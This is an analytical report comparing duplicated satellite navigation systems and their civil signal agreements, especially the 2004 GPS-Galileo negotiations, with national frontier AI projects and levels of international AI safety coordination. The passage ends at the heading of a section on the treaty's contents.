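# Redundant national AI systems and international safety coordination, compared with satellite navigation

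## What is being compared, and the terms it needs

A global navigation satellite system, or GNSS, is a set of satellites whose radio signals let a receiver work out its position and the time. Four such systems cover the whole Earth: the American GPS, the Russian GLONASS, the European Union's Galileo and the Chinese BeiDou. The other three largely do what GPS does, and a main reason for having them was to avoid depending on an American service. Most of these systems nevertheless came to work together. Their owners agreed that civil signals should not interfere with one another and that receivers should be able to combine them. The owners never agreed to restrain military use or limit jamming.

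States now give similar reasons for building their own frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. This duplication could make agreement on AI safety harder, because more governments would have to consent and each would have its own project to protect. Satellite navigation suggests that it doesn't have to, at least for some kinds of agreement. Judging how far the comparison holds requires some knowledge of both technologies and a few defined terms.

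### How satellite navigation works

GPS has 31 satellites at a height of about 20,200 kilometres, 27 in operation and the rest in reserve, according to NIST's *How Do You Measure Your Location Using GPS?*, an explainer from the American measurement agency. Each satellite carries several atomic clocks, which keep time to within three billionths of a second, and constantly broadcasts its position and the time. A receiver compares the time in the signal with its own clock and multiplies the difference by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. A timing error of a millionth of a second changes the calculated distance by about 300 metres.

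The distance to one satellite places the receiver somewhere on a sphere around that satellite. A second distance narrows this to the circle where two spheres meet, and a third to two points. Three distances would nearly be enough if the receiver had a perfect clock. Because its clock is imperfect, it needs a fourth satellite to correct the error, as NOAA's *The Global Positioning System* explains. Each satellite *i* at a known position *sᵢ* supplies one equation, *c·tᵢ = |r − sᵢ| + c·b*, where *c* is the speed of light, *tᵢ* the apparent travel time, *r* the receiver's position and *b* its clock error. The three coordinates of the position and the clock error make four unknowns, so the receiver needs four equations. The resulting position is accurate to about 4.9 metres, and more accurate in modern phones that use additional signals.

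The receiver sends nothing back, so the operator of an open signal (one anyone may receive free of charge) does not know who is listening and cannot refuse one user while serving another. The operator can degrade or stop the broadcast for everyone it reaches. Anyone with a transmitter can also jam the signal locally, by overwhelming it with radio noise, or spoof it, by broadcasting a false one.

Navigation powers also broadcast encrypted signals for their own governments and armed forces. Galileo's is the Public Regulated Service, which EU Space's *Galileo Public Regulated Service* describes as a service for authorised users in security and defence that strongly resists jamming and spoofing. The modern GPS equivalent is the M-code. *Overview of the GPS M Code Signal*, by its designers Barker, Betz and colleagues, explains why the M-code shares its frequencies with civilian signals. Suitable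 spectrum was scarce, so it had to fit into the two bands GPS already used, centred on 1575.42 and 1227.6 megahertz. The designers left the civil signal in the middle of each band and put most of the M-code's power at the edges.

The placement has military consequences. An older military signal lies directly over the civil one, so jamming the civil signal at least degrades the military one too, according to the trade magazine GPS World. *The M-Code*, a Penn State course page, reports that Department of Defense planners dropped the idea of raising the older signal's power because it interfered with civil reception. The M-code is separated from the civil signal, so American forces can send it at high power without disturbing civilians, and can jam the civil signal over a battlefield while still navigating themselves. But if another state placed a signal over the M-code, the Americans could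 not jam that signal without also jamming their own. Signal placement was therefore a matter for diplomats as well as engineers, particularly in the talks behind the 2004 agreement on GPS and Galileo.

### Frontier AI and who controls access to it

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a report for the World Internet Conference (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), defines frontier AI by what it can do. It sets no threshold of size or computing power, because the boundary moves as the technology advances. The core of a frontier AI system is usually one large model, a network of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection's strength is a number called a weight, and training adjusts the weights until the model performs well.

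*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several stages of training. Developers first collect and clean very large amounts of text, images and other data. Pre-training then runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and gives the model broad knowledge. Post-training refines the model for particular uses, and takes less computing but a good deal of human labour. Finally, the developer adds filters, tools and an interface, and releases the product.

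Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Staying at the frontier costs far more, because most of the computing goes into experiments and unreleased models. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only a tenth of it going to the final training runs of released models. Epoch AI also estimated that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in total in 2025: $4.1 billion on computing for research and training, $2.7 billion on computing to serve customers, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else.

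Developers that follow the leaders can spend less. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, each spent a little over $300 million, MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025 and Z.ai in the first six. A company that has learned from the leaders which ideas work can skip much of the exploration. It can also use distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. The price of duplication for a government therefore depends heavily on whether it wants to lead or only to have a good enough system of its own.

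A few companies use much of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI alone had computing power equal to 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2025. Together with Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta, all of them American, it probably used somewhat under half of the world's working supply. Computing power is even more concentrated by country. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the United States' share of the global total at 75% and China's at 15%.

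How a developer releases a model determines who controls access to it. A closed model stays on servers that the developer owns or rents, and customers send it requests over the internet. The developer can refuse a person, a company or a country, and the government with authority over the developer can order it to do so, as the United States did with its export order of June 2026. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough chips can run a copy. Nobody can withdraw the copies people have downloaded, whereas an open navigation signal lasts only as long as its owner keeps transmitting. The copies do fall behind as newer models appear.

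Sovereign AI is AI that a state or group of states can build, run or keep using without another state's permission. Few states have it in full. A government may own its data centres but buy foreign chips, or train its own model on a foreign company's servers. CSET proposes the term "partial sovereignty" for such mixtures. The degree of duplication in AI can therefore differ between layers such as chips, data centres and models.

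### Compatibility, interoperability and mutual recognition

Two systems are compatible if both can operate at once without either causing unacceptable harm to the other. Two bus companies, for example, are compatible if they can use the same street without blocking each other's stops. Systems are interoperable if using them together gives people a better result than using either alone. The bus companies become interoperable when they accept the same ticket, so that passengers can change between them and make trips that neither company offers alone.

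The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs page *International Committee on Global Navigation Satellite Systems (ICG)* sets out the definitions of compatibility and interoperability that navigation providers agreed on in 2008. The providers decided that all signals must be compatible and that open signals should also be interoperable "to the maximum extent possible". Encrypted signals need only be compatible. Providers should keep them apart from other systems' signals, and where some overlap is unavoidable, the providers concerned have to find a solution between themselves. In Inside GNSS's *Inside Galileo*, one of the European negotiators describes compatibility as a constraint and interoperability as an aspiration. Engineers can express compatibility as a numerical limit on how far one system may weaken reception of another. Interoperability depends on how the signals are designed. If two systems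 centre their open signals on the same frequency and spread the power in the same way, one cheap receiver can use both, which gives its owner more satellites in view between tall buildings.

Mutual recognition means that one authority accepts another's test or certificate instead of repeating it. For example, under a 2025 directive (available on EUR-Lex), EU member states recognise driving licences that other members have issued under a common standard. But they may not recognise a licence based on a test taken outside the EU. The European Commission's *Driving licence exchange and recognition in the EU* gives the example of a driver who exchanged a Chilean licence for a Spanish one and then has to check whether the next EU country will honour it.

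Countries can accept each other's test results without a common standard, although having one helps. SECO's *International Agreements*, a Swiss government page, uses the term "traditional agreement" for one in which the importing country accepts tests by approved laboratories in the exporting country, but the product must still meet the importing country's rules. The agreement between the EU and the United States in Trade Compliance Center's *European Union Mutual Recognition Agreement* works the same way. Similarly, one government could accept another's measurement of how much an AI model helps with cyberattacks and still decide for itself how much help is too much.

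### Four levels of safety coordination

Safety coordination is joint action by states on AI risk. It ranges from a shared questionnaire to a treaty with inspectors, so it is useful to classify it by how much a state has to disclose or give up.

1. **Common measurement and tests.** States agree on how to measure what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, and may test models jointly. Without this, as Qiao and colleagues observe, the same model can yield different conclusions under different benchmarks. They would start with exchanges of method and joint evaluations and come to mutual recognition of results only gradually.
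2. **Incident reporting and crisis channels.** States tell each other about accidents, near misses and attacks, in a common format, and name officials who can reach one another quickly.
3. **Common safety requirements for developers.** States oblige companies to do the same things, for instance to test a model for dangerous abilities before release or to keep records that an outside reviewer can check.
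4. **Verified limits on development or use.** States agree not to train certain systems, or not to use AI for certain purposes, and have some means of checking that the others comply.

A government can skip a level. For example, two rivals might set up a hotline without sharing any tests. The second level is also less developed than its modest demands would suggest. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries on public information up to August 2026 and found relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses in only about a quarter of them. Fewer than 30% had such arrangements for cross-border warnings and joint exercises. Their proposals mostly concern the first three levels, though they suggest exploring tools that the fourth would need, such as hardware attestation, in which a chip supplies evidence about its own state or the software it runs. They propose no limit on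 training and do not cover military AI.

### The questions for each case, and what an analogy can prove

Four questions apply to every case, in navigation and in AI:

- Why did the state duplicate a system that already existed?
- What did each side gain by cooperating?
- What did the parties leave out of the agreement?
- Could each side observe whether the other complied?

Motives matter because they affect what a state will trade away. A government that fears losing access in a war is unlikely to give up its own system for a promise of supply, though it may readily accept a common civil standard. One that mainly wants an industry or prestige may bargain differently. What each state gains helps to explain whether an agreement lasts. What the agreement omits matters because it limits what can be concluded from a success, since two states can share a civil signal and still prepare to jam each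 other.

The comparison with satellite navigation can refute the claim that duplicating a strategic technology rules out agreement between rivals, because one case of rivals doing both is enough. It cannot show that agreement is likely or that duplication helped bring it about, since the same states might have agreed on more, and sooner, if they had shared a single system. Navigation powers are also a very small sample, and people cite them largely because they did reach agreements.

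The mechanism behind the navigation agreements may carry over to AI if its causes are present there too. Interference between two navigation signals tends to hurt both owners at once, and any state with a suitable antenna can measure the frequency and strength of what a satellite transmits. Some of AI safety is similar, since outsiders can test a released model and compare their results. The agreements are a much weaker guide to limits on training, because a training run takes place inside a building, where it is harder for outsiders to observe, and its dangers may fall on people other than those who ordered it.

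## Dependence on GPS, and the systems of Russia, India and Japan

For most of the 1990s, the American military deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, a practice called Selective Availability. This showed other governments that depending on GPS meant using a free service with no say in how accurate it was or whether it would continue in a crisis.

### How Selective Availability worked

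The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, describe two methods. One, called dither, varied the rate of the satellites' clocks. The other, called epsilon, put wrong orbital data into the broadcast, so receivers calculated from a false satellite position.

Dither shifted each signal's apparent travel time, and therefore the distance the receiver calculated. A receiver can treat a clock error shared by all the satellites as part of its own clock error and still find its position. But these shifts differed between satellites, so ordinary receivers could not remove them, although military receivers with the right keys could.

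The Department of Defense committed to keeping the horizontal error of the civilian GPS service within 100 metres. Only the president and the secretary of defense, together called the National Command Authority, could remove the deliberate degradation of the signal or raise it above the usual limit. They set it very low during the Persian Gulf War and the first phase of the occupation of Haiti. In the Gulf, many American troops carried civilian receivers, which the degradation would have affected. Accuracy for everyone else therefore depended on what American forces needed at the time.

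Civilians could correct much of the deliberate error with differential GPS, in which a station at a precisely known location measures the error in the signals and broadcasts corrections to nearby receivers. The US Coast Guard ran such a network, accurate to between one and three metres according to *Frequently Asked Questions About Selective Availability* (2001), an official American page. The Coast Guard was therefore correcting errors that another part of the American government had introduced. Other countries could also build correction stations, but these would have been useless if the United States had stopped the signal altogether.

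### Accuracy after May 2000

The United States switched Selective Availability off shortly after midnight, Washington time, on 2 May 2000. Monitoring stations in Kentucky, Antarctica, Krasnoyarsk in Russia and Wuhan in China recorded the change at the same moment. *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability* compares full days of measurements from before and after the change at a station in Erlanger, Kentucky. There, 95% of the calculated positions fell within 45.0 metres on 1 May and within 6.3 metres on 3 May. The station used two frequencies to correct for delays in the upper atmosphere, which most receivers of the time could not do. Ordinary users could expect accuracy of 10 to 20 metres or better.

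President Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, gave transport safety, science and commerce as reasons for the decision. He had promised in 1996 to end the degradation by 2006, and the government's threat assessments now found that ending it early would do little harm to national security. Lewis (2004), in *Galileo and GPS*, gives a motive that Clinton did not mention, which is that American officials feared the degradation was making other countries doubt the service and giving them a reason to build their own. If he is right, the prospect of duplicate systems improved GPS for everyone before any European satellite was in orbit.

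The United States kept the ability to withhold the service. Clinton announced in the same statement that American forces had shown they could deny GPS signals in a chosen region. The White House (2000) presented this as good news for business, because users elsewhere would not notice. But a country that might be in the chosen region had previously faced a moderate loss of accuracy, shared with the rest of the world, and now faced the possible loss of the signal in a war.

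In September 2007 President George W. Bush agreed to stop buying satellites that could degrade the civil signal. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2007) described the decision as a sign of commitment to users around the world. Accuracy did not change, because the degradation had been off for seven years. But the decision made the promise not to degrade the signal harder to reverse, because the new generation of satellites, GPS III, would lack the capability. The United States could still deny the signal in particular regions, and by 2007 Europe, China and India had all committed to building their own systems.

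### The Kargil story

Indian accounts often trace the country's navigation system to the Kargil war of 1999, when Pakistani troops occupied mountain positions on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir. India reportedly asked the United States for GPS data on the area and was refused.

The story is hard to trace back to the war. Inside GNSS's *Legislative Situation in India Regarding Satellite Navigation* attributes it to an article in The Times of India of 5 April 2014, fifteen years after the war and one day after India launched its second navigation satellite. The blog Brown Pundits (2014) carried a version the same month that gives no source for the refusal. Ajey Lele (2016), a retired Indian Air Force officer at a defence institute in New Delhi, looked into the question for a reader. He found no publicly available official information about any American denial, only a few references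 in the media.

Other evidence contradicts the broadest version, in which India lost the use of GPS. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air War at the Top of the World* (2012), the military analyst Ben Lambeth describes Indian MiG-21 pilots using GPS receivers and stopwatches to bomb at night, so the civil signal was evidently available. He attributes much of the air force's improvement during the war to its switch from manual dive bombing to GPS-aided bombing from safer heights. According to the official American page, Selective Availability could only be applied globally, so the United States could not have used it against India alone.

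Some versions of the story make little technical sense. ThePrint's *India's NavIC is not fully functional even after 27 years* (2026) says the United States denied "GPS access to reveal the locations of the Pakistani Army". GPS satellites broadcast signals and do not observe anyone, so they could not have revealed those locations. India may have asked for something else that could loosely be called "GPS data", such as satellite images, precise maps or access to the encrypted military signal, and the United States may have refused, but no document or named participant confirms this. C3S, a research centre in Chennai, states the refusal as fact. It quotes S. Ramakrishnan, the director of an Indian space centre, on the danger that a foreign country may deny service in wartime, but his remark is about the general risk, not the events of 1999.

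India approved its navigation programme in May 2006, seven years after the war. This timing is consistent with a slow response to a refusal, but equally with other motives. Lele's reply puts the start of development at around 2010, which is too late given the 2006 approval.

### The Taiwan Strait story

The Chinese story is better sourced, though the evidence for it is also thin. In March 1996 China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan to intimidate the island before its presidential election. More than a decade later, a retired senior Chinese military official told the South China Morning Post that the first missile had hit its target but "we lost track of the second and the third". According to Chan in *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent*, this was the first time a senior officer had said publicly that Washington denied China access to GPS, and the episode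 prompted China to build its own system.

The number of missiles matches the three that China fired on 8 March. The official also appears to have had inside knowledge, unlike anyone in the Kargil story. But he is anonymous, he spoke long after the event, and no second witness or technical record supports him. The article also wrongly links the crisis to President Lee Teng-hui's description of relations with China as "state-to-state", which dates from 1999.

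Losing track of a missile doesn't prove American interference, because a faulty receiver, a broken radio link or a failure in the missile itself could have the same result. Selective Availability can't explain a loss confined to the strait, for the same reason as in Kargil, and a worldwide interruption would have affected GPS users everywhere. Local jamming by American forces is possible, but there is no public evidence of it. Later versions of the story, in which the missiles missed their targets because GPS signals were interrupted, go beyond what the official was quoted as saying. China had already named satellite navigation as a goal in the 1980s, so the crisis can at most have made that goal more urgent.

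Neither story is good evidence that the United States cut off a particular country. Both may be evidence of what Indian and Chinese officials came to believe, and a government can act on a belief even if it is false. The concern also had a basis apart from the stories, because American leaders had openly degraded the civil signal for years and then announced that they could deny it region by region.

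### GLONASS

The Soviet Union began launching GLONASS satellites in 1982, while GPS was still under construction. It had never depended on GPS and was duplicating the military system of a Cold War adversary, so a promise of access to GPS would probably not have changed its plans.

GLONASS had a full set of satellites in orbit by 1995, according to the Indian air power research centre CAPS (2021), but the Russian government then neglected it because of the country's economic troubles. The early satellites lasted only a few years, so the constellation shrank quickly once Russia stopped replacing them, and fewer than ten were working by 2001. President Vladimir Putin ordered its revival that year. Russia launched improved satellites, brought in India as a partner and restored the full constellation of 24 in 2011. GLONASS was therefore not a dependable alternative to GPS for roughly fifteen years.

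Russia also separated its signals differently. GPS satellites all transmit on the same frequency, and a receiver tells them apart by matching the code each one uses, a method called code division. GLONASS satellites originally all used the same code but transmitted on different frequencies, so a receiver told them apart by tuning, as a radio does with stations. This method is called frequency division. In the main GLONASS band, channel *k* is centred on *1602 + 0.5625k* megahertz, with *k* running from −7 to 6. Two satellites on opposite sides of the Earth can share a channel because no receiver on the ground can see both, so these 14 channels are enough for 24 satellites.

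The design made compatibility with GPS easy but interoperability harder. The two systems' main civil signals occupy neighbouring bands, so they interfere little. However, a combined receiver must cover a wider range of frequencies and correct for small delays that vary from channel to channel. CAPS therefore describes receivers for both systems as more complicated to develop. Ordinary phones nevertheless now use both. Russia has since added code-division signals to its newer satellites, which brought its system closer to the others.

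In 2025 Russia still maintained a GLONASS constellation of about 24 satellites, although many had outlived their design lives. In March 2026 Lele told ThePrint that Indian military equipment relied on GPS and GLONASS for navigation.

### The dispute over ground stations in 2014

Satellite navigation also needs ground stations to track the satellites and measure errors in their clocks and orbits. Stations spread around the world do this better than stations in one country. In 2012 Russia asked to place several GLONASS monitoring stations in the United States. The State Department was open to the idea, but the Pentagon and the CIA worried that the stations could help Russia spy or improve the accuracy of its weapons. In December 2013 Congress barred such stations unless senior defence and intelligence officials certified that they were safe or waived the requirement.

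Russia annexed Crimea three months later, and the United States imposed sanctions. In May 2014 Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Rogozin announced that Russia would suspend 11 stations on its territory that received GPS signals for scientific work, such as measuring movements of the Earth's crust. He threatened to close them permanently in September if the two governments could not agree on stations in the United States. On 1 June Russia announced that it had taken measures to prevent any military use of the stations' data.

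The United States was wary of the GLONASS stations for security reasons before the crisis began. Rogozin suspended the GPS stations in Russia in retaliation, and announced limits on other space cooperation at the same time. The suspension had almost no effect on people using GPS in Russia, because the satellites kept broadcasting and the United States did not need those stations to operate them. Cooperation that depended on access to another state's territory was easier to withdraw. Each government could stop hosting the other's equipment with little harm to itself, but interfering with the other's open signals would have harmed users of both systems, including its own citizens.

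### NavIC

India's system, NavIC, is regional. It covers India and the area up to 1,500 kilometres beyond its borders, so it needs far fewer satellites than a global system, which needs about 24. Its satellites all take one day to orbit the Earth, so they remain over the same part of the world. The design has three satellites that appear fixed above the equator and four in tilted orbits that swing north and south of it. The Planetary Society's *How India built NavIC, the country's own GPS network* also lists 15 ground sites across India.

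eoPortal's *IRNSS (Indian Regional Navigational Satellite System)*, which uses the system's original name, dates the first launch to 1 July 2013. NavIC offers an open service, designed to be accurate to within 20 metres, and a restricted one for strategic users. By March 2017 India had spent about $375–380 million on it, including launches and ground infrastructure, according to its national auditor, whose figures appear in The Space Review's *NavIC* (2026). The Indian Space Research Organisation, or ISRO, had the system declared operational by 2018.

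Six of the 11 navigation satellites ISRO had launched by early 2026 failed wholly or partly. Many of the problems came from atomic clocks bought in Switzerland. The clocks on the first satellite stopped working about three years after launch, and clocks from the same source also failed on Galileo satellites. In August 2017 ISRO tried to replace the first satellite, but the rocket's heat shield did not come off and the replacement was lost. In January 2025 NVS-02 reached a temporary orbit but could not climb to its final one, because a command signal never reached a valve in its engine.

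By 2025 only four of NavIC's 11 satellites could provide position and timing, according to figures India's science minister gave parliament, as reported by ThePrint. Four others could only broadcast messages, one was out of service and two had not reached their intended orbits. On 13 March 2026 the clock on one of the four working satellites stopped, three days after the satellite completed its ten-year design life, according to ISRO's *IRNSS-1F successfully completed its mission life of 10 years* (2026). GPS World (2026) counted three satellites still able to provide positioning. A receiver needs four, so NavIC could no longer provide a position on its own.

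India launched a replacement, NVS-03, on 30 October 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *ISRO Successfully Places NVS-03 Satellite into Designated Orbit* (2026) described the system as restored to its minimum of four satellites. That description was somewhat premature, because NVS-03 was still in a temporary orbit, the stage at which NVS-02 had failed. ISRO's chairman, V. Narayanan, reported that the satellite's solar panels had opened and that it was in good health. The New Indian Express's *NVS-03 to strengthen navigation, but entire constellation best for full service* (2026) reported that he expected it to start sending information within a week, but cautioned that better civilian service would have to wait for all seven satellites.

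NavIC does have users. Narayanan counted more than 10,400 locomotives and about 64,000 fishing vessels that India tracks with navigation satellites. But few Indians can easily use NavIC on their phones, and the armed forces, whose independence was a main reason for building it, still rely on American and Russian signals. India had also replaced part of its dependence on a foreign service with dependence on foreign components. It has since developed its own atomic clock, and NVS-03 carried the third of these clocks into orbit. The remaining weakness is mostly the small number of satellites. Only four work, so the next clock failure would again leave India without an independent position service.

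### QZSS

Japan, an American ally, initially had a different main problem with GPS. Tall buildings and mountains blocked signals from satellites low in the sky. The Quasi-Zenith Satellite System (QZSS) uses tilted, elongated orbits that keep each satellite high over Japan for many hours a day. The orbits are staggered so that at least one satellite is always nearly overhead.

Japan's QZSS satellites broadcast signals on GPS frequencies and in GPS formats, so a receiver can treat them as extra GPS satellites. They also send corrections that let suitable equipment find its position to within centimetres. Japan coordinated the design with the United States, and the official American page *2007 News Items* (2007) lists a joint announcement on GPS cooperation in May of that year, three years before the first QZSS satellite flew. Cooperation has since extended to defence, with a QZSS satellite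 launched in February 2025 carrying an American sensor for watching objects in space.

Japan started regular QZSS service with four satellites in November 2018, and the 2025 launch brought the number to five. It plans to have seven, enough to provide positions over Japan even if GPS is unavailable. But in December 2025 an H3 rocket failed, and Japan lost one of the two satellites it still needed. The planned expansion makes it harder to describe QZSS as only a supplement to GPS. In 2004, Lewis listed Japan among the governments that wanted national satellite capabilities partly to avoid an American monopoly. Japan has pursued that independence gradually and with American help, using signals that make GPS more useful in the meantime.

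## Galileo: Europe builds its own system and agrees a common signal with the United States

Japan accepted American help while it built QZSS, but the European Union, most of whose members were also American allies, set out to build a complete global system under European control. The plan caused a dispute with the United States that lasted more than four years. It ended in 2004 with a treaty in which both sides agreed to broadcast a common civil signal.

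### Why Europe wanted its own system

Lewis thinks Europe built Galileo mainly for political reasons. In 2000 a group led by Carl Bildt, a former Swedish prime minister, concluded that Europe should not depend on outsiders for space infrastructure with strategic or commercial uses. French President Jacques Chirac warned that without Galileo, Europe would become an "American vassal".

European economies already relied on GPS. AIN's *Agreement on Galileo seen as enhancing GPS*, an aviation trade article from a few months after the treaty, lists construction, surveying, communications and banking among the activities that depended on it. The Pentagon guaranteed the service only to itself and certain allied forces, and in 2000 Washington had announced that it could deny the signal region by region. A user with no guarantee can reasonably want an alternative even if a cutoff is unlikely. Lewis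 sees no chance that the United States would have shut off GPS for Europe, which is why many Americans did not believe the European explanation and suspected a commercial motive.

Europeans also objected to military control of GPS. The US Air Force ran the system and had little incentive to improve it for civilians, who often need more reliability and redundancy than armed forces do. Lewis points out that an American review in the mid-1990s had raised many of the same complaints.

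Galileo was also an industrial project. The European Commission's *Galileo GPS Agreement* (2004) forecast a world market of 3 billion receivers and €250 billion a year by 2010, and more than 150,000 skilled jobs in Europe. A private operator was to pay at least two-thirds of the deployment cost, or €1.4 billion, and start the service in 2008. That plan collapsed in 2007, and the EU paid for the system from public funds instead, which suggests that it valued autonomy more than profit. Galileo's first services began only in December 2016.

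### Objections in Washington

American officials thought European governments should spend the money on their weak armed forces instead. They also feared that the EU would require aircraft or ships to use Galileo, or withhold the technical details of its signals, and so shut American manufacturers out of the market. Another worry was China, which had joined Galileo as a partner and, according to press reports, was interested in the encrypted Public Regulated Service (PRS).

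The most serious objection was military. Galileo's planned signals might have overlapped the M-code, in which case American forces could not have jammed Galileo in a war without also jamming their own signal.

According to Lewis, some Americans suspected that Europe had chosen the overlap deliberately, but AIN reports that Galileo's designers did not know the M-code's frequency and characteristics. They had little room elsewhere in any case. In Inside GNSS, Günter Hein, a German engineer who took part in the talks, recalls that the only free gaps in the suitable part of the spectrum were about 4 megahertz wide. A wider signal allows more precise measurement of its arrival time, so a system confined to those gaps could not have matched GPS. *On Generalized Signal Waveforms for Satellite Navigation* (Ávila Rodríguez, 2008) describes a plan from 2000 that used such narrow bands. European engineers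 soon dropped it, partly because better receivers could not have overcome the signal's limited precision, and turned to designs that could share frequencies with GPS.

In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the American deputy secretary of defense, wrote to the defence ministers of the 15 EU members. He asked them to press their civilian colleagues to keep Galileo out of the spectrum intended for the M-code. Lewis thinks the letter may have backfired, because it could seem heavy-handed and because most European defence ministries had much less influence over civilian policy than the Pentagon had in Washington.

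American officials first argued that a modernised GPS would make Galileo unnecessary, and then that Galileo should be a subordinate part of GPS. By 2003 they recognised that they could not stop Europe if it was determined to build Galileo, and accepted two independent systems, provided they were compatible.

### From the 1999 mandate to the failed round of 2004

According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Decision of the Council and the Representatives* (2004), the member governments authorised the Commission on 30 September 1999 to open talks with the United States. The Commission then set up a Signal Task Force of specialists from national agencies, universities, industry and the European Space Agency. In March 2002 European transport ministers approved Galileo's development phase and made compatibility and interoperability with GPS main aims of the design.

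According to Hein, formal technical negotiations began in 2002. A joint working group met about twice a year, alternating between Washington and European capitals. The delegations exchanged written analyses before and after each meeting, eventually producing several thousand pages. Europe proposed a signal, American analysts tested its effects on GPS receivers, and Europe replied with a modified design and new calculations. Hein writes that "we often left the meetings very frustrated."

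In early 2004, a round of talks in Washington ended without agreement on Galileo's open signal, according to CORDIS's *EU and US fail to agree on interoperability of satellite navigation systems*, an EU news item based on reports in New Scientist. Europe wanted a design called BOC(1.5,1.5) because it would give civilian users the best accuracy. The United States proposed BOC(1,1), which would keep the open signal further from the M-code, but Europe feared it would make Galileo less accurate for its commercial users.

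The two sides met again in February and announced an outline agreement that month. Europe accepted the American position on the signal, as well as a principle of non-discrimination in trade, and the United States agreed to adopt the same civil signal for future GPS satellites. Negotiators initialled the text on 11 May, and ministers signed it on 26 June 2004 at Dromoland Castle in Ireland.

### Which signals Europe gave up

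Accounts of the European concession differ. CORDIS reported that the dispute was over BOC(1.5,1.5). Hein recalls that Europe gave up BOC(15,2.5), which he describes as part of the original open service. Lewis and AIN describe the concession more generally, as moving Galileo away from the M-code. The treaty's annex, printed in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement on the Promotion, Provision and use of Galileo and GPS* (2008), can resolve these differences.

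BOC stands for binary offset carrier. The transmitter multiplies its code by a fast square wave, which moves most of the signal's power from the centre frequency into two bands, one on each side. In the notation BOC(*m*,*n*), *m* is the frequency of the square wave and *n* is the rate of the code, both in units of 1.023 megahertz. The square wave's frequency sets how far the two bands lie from the centre, and the code rate sets how wide they are. Each main band runs from about *(m − n) × 1.023* to *(m + n) × 1.023* megahertz from the centre, with weaker power beyond. The table applies this formula to the signals in the dispute, all centred on 1575.42 megahertz.

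| Signal | Use | Main bands, distance from centre (MHz) |
|---|---|---|
| BOC(2,2) | Galileo open service, early plan | 0 to 4.1 |
| BOC(1.5,1.5) | Galileo open service, European preference in early 2004 | 0 to 3.1 |
| BOC(1,1) | Galileo open service, as agreed | 0 to 2.0 |
| BOC(10,5) | GPS M-code | 5.1 to 15.3 |
| BOC(14,2) | Galileo PRS, early plan | 12.3 to 16.4 |
| BOC(15,2.5) | Galileo PRS, as agreed | 12.8 to 17.9 |

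The annex assigns BOC(15,2.5) to the encrypted PRS and BOC(1,1) to every other Galileo service in this band. Europe may have removed BOC(15,2.5) from the open service, as Hein recalls, but it kept the signal for the PRS.

The annex records only the outcome. The best source for the earlier positions is Ávila Rodríguez, who worked at Hein's institute and traces both services through successive plans. The open service went from BOC(2,2) to BOC(1.5,1.5) and then to BOC(1,1), and a plan submitted to ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, confirms the starting point. The PRS moved from BOC(14,2) to BOC(15,2.5). Europe thus made concessions on both signals. It narrowed the open one, which widened the gap between it and the inner edge of the M-code from about 1 megahertz to about 3, and it moved the encrypted one outwards.

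The main bands of the PRS and the M-code still overlap between about 12.8 and 15.3 megahertz from the centre. But the PRS is strongest near 15.3 megahertz, where the M-code's power falls to almost nothing. The agreed version also uses a "cosine" square wave, shifted by a quarter of a cycle, which puts less power on the side facing the M-code. Both governments judged the remaining overlap harmless. Loyola de Palacio, the European transport commissioner, told reporters there would be "no problem in terms of overlap of frequencies", according to Times Higher Education's *U.S., EU to Sign Landmark GPS-Galileo Agreement* (2004).

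Because the open signals were in the middle of the band and the encrypted ones towards the edges, American forces could jam the civil signals of both systems and keep using the M-code. European forces could do the same and keep using the PRS. Ávila Rodríguez observes that the agreement gave the PRS the same standing as the M-code.

### Measuring harmful interference

The negotiators needed a way to calculate how much one signal would interfere with the other before they could agree that the two were compatible. According to Hein, no accepted method existed for two navigation systems that shared a band. The negotiators developed one based on the ratio of a signal's strength to the background noise in the receiver.

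If *C* is the power of the wanted signal, *N₀* the noise already present in each hertz of bandwidth, and *I* the extra noise that the other system causes, the effective ratio falls from *C/N₀* to *C/(N₀ + I)*. The loss in decibels is *10 × log₁₀(1 + I/N₀)*. To find *I*, engineers multiply the power of each interfering satellite in view by a measure of how much its spectrum overlaps with that of the wanted signal, then add up the results. They must also account for the receiver's bandwidth, because a receiver admits only part of the interference.

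Hein gives the agreed ceiling as a loss of 0.1 decibels for the worst-placed user, a fall of about 2.3% in the effective ratio (10^(−0.1/10) ≈ 0.977). American analysts had calculated that the disputed Galileo signal could cause military receivers to lose more than 0.5 decibels. A loss of 0.5 decibels is a fall of about 11%, nearly five times as large as the agreed ceiling.

The ceiling was strict. For satellites in fixed positions above the equator, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, used 0.3 decibels, or about 6.7%. The ITU had no figure for satellites in the lower orbits that GPS and Galileo use. Hein also notes that a poor antenna alone can reduce a receiver's signal by around 10 decibels, or 90%. However, an antenna affects only its owner, while interference from a constellation reaches every user of the other system.

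The delegations also had to agree on how to calculate the interaction between two BOC signals. At first they used different conventions, and their estimates of the loss differed by up to 0.3 decibels, three times the eventual limit. They could therefore disagree on whether a signal was acceptable. Resolving this took several rounds of meetings. A separate argument, over errors from signals reflected off buildings, took another 12 to 18 months and many simulations.

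Hein adds that measurements from Galileo's test satellites confirmed the calculations. The first of these satellites launched at the end of 2005, so the 2004 agreement must have been based on models alone.

### What the 2004 treaty contains

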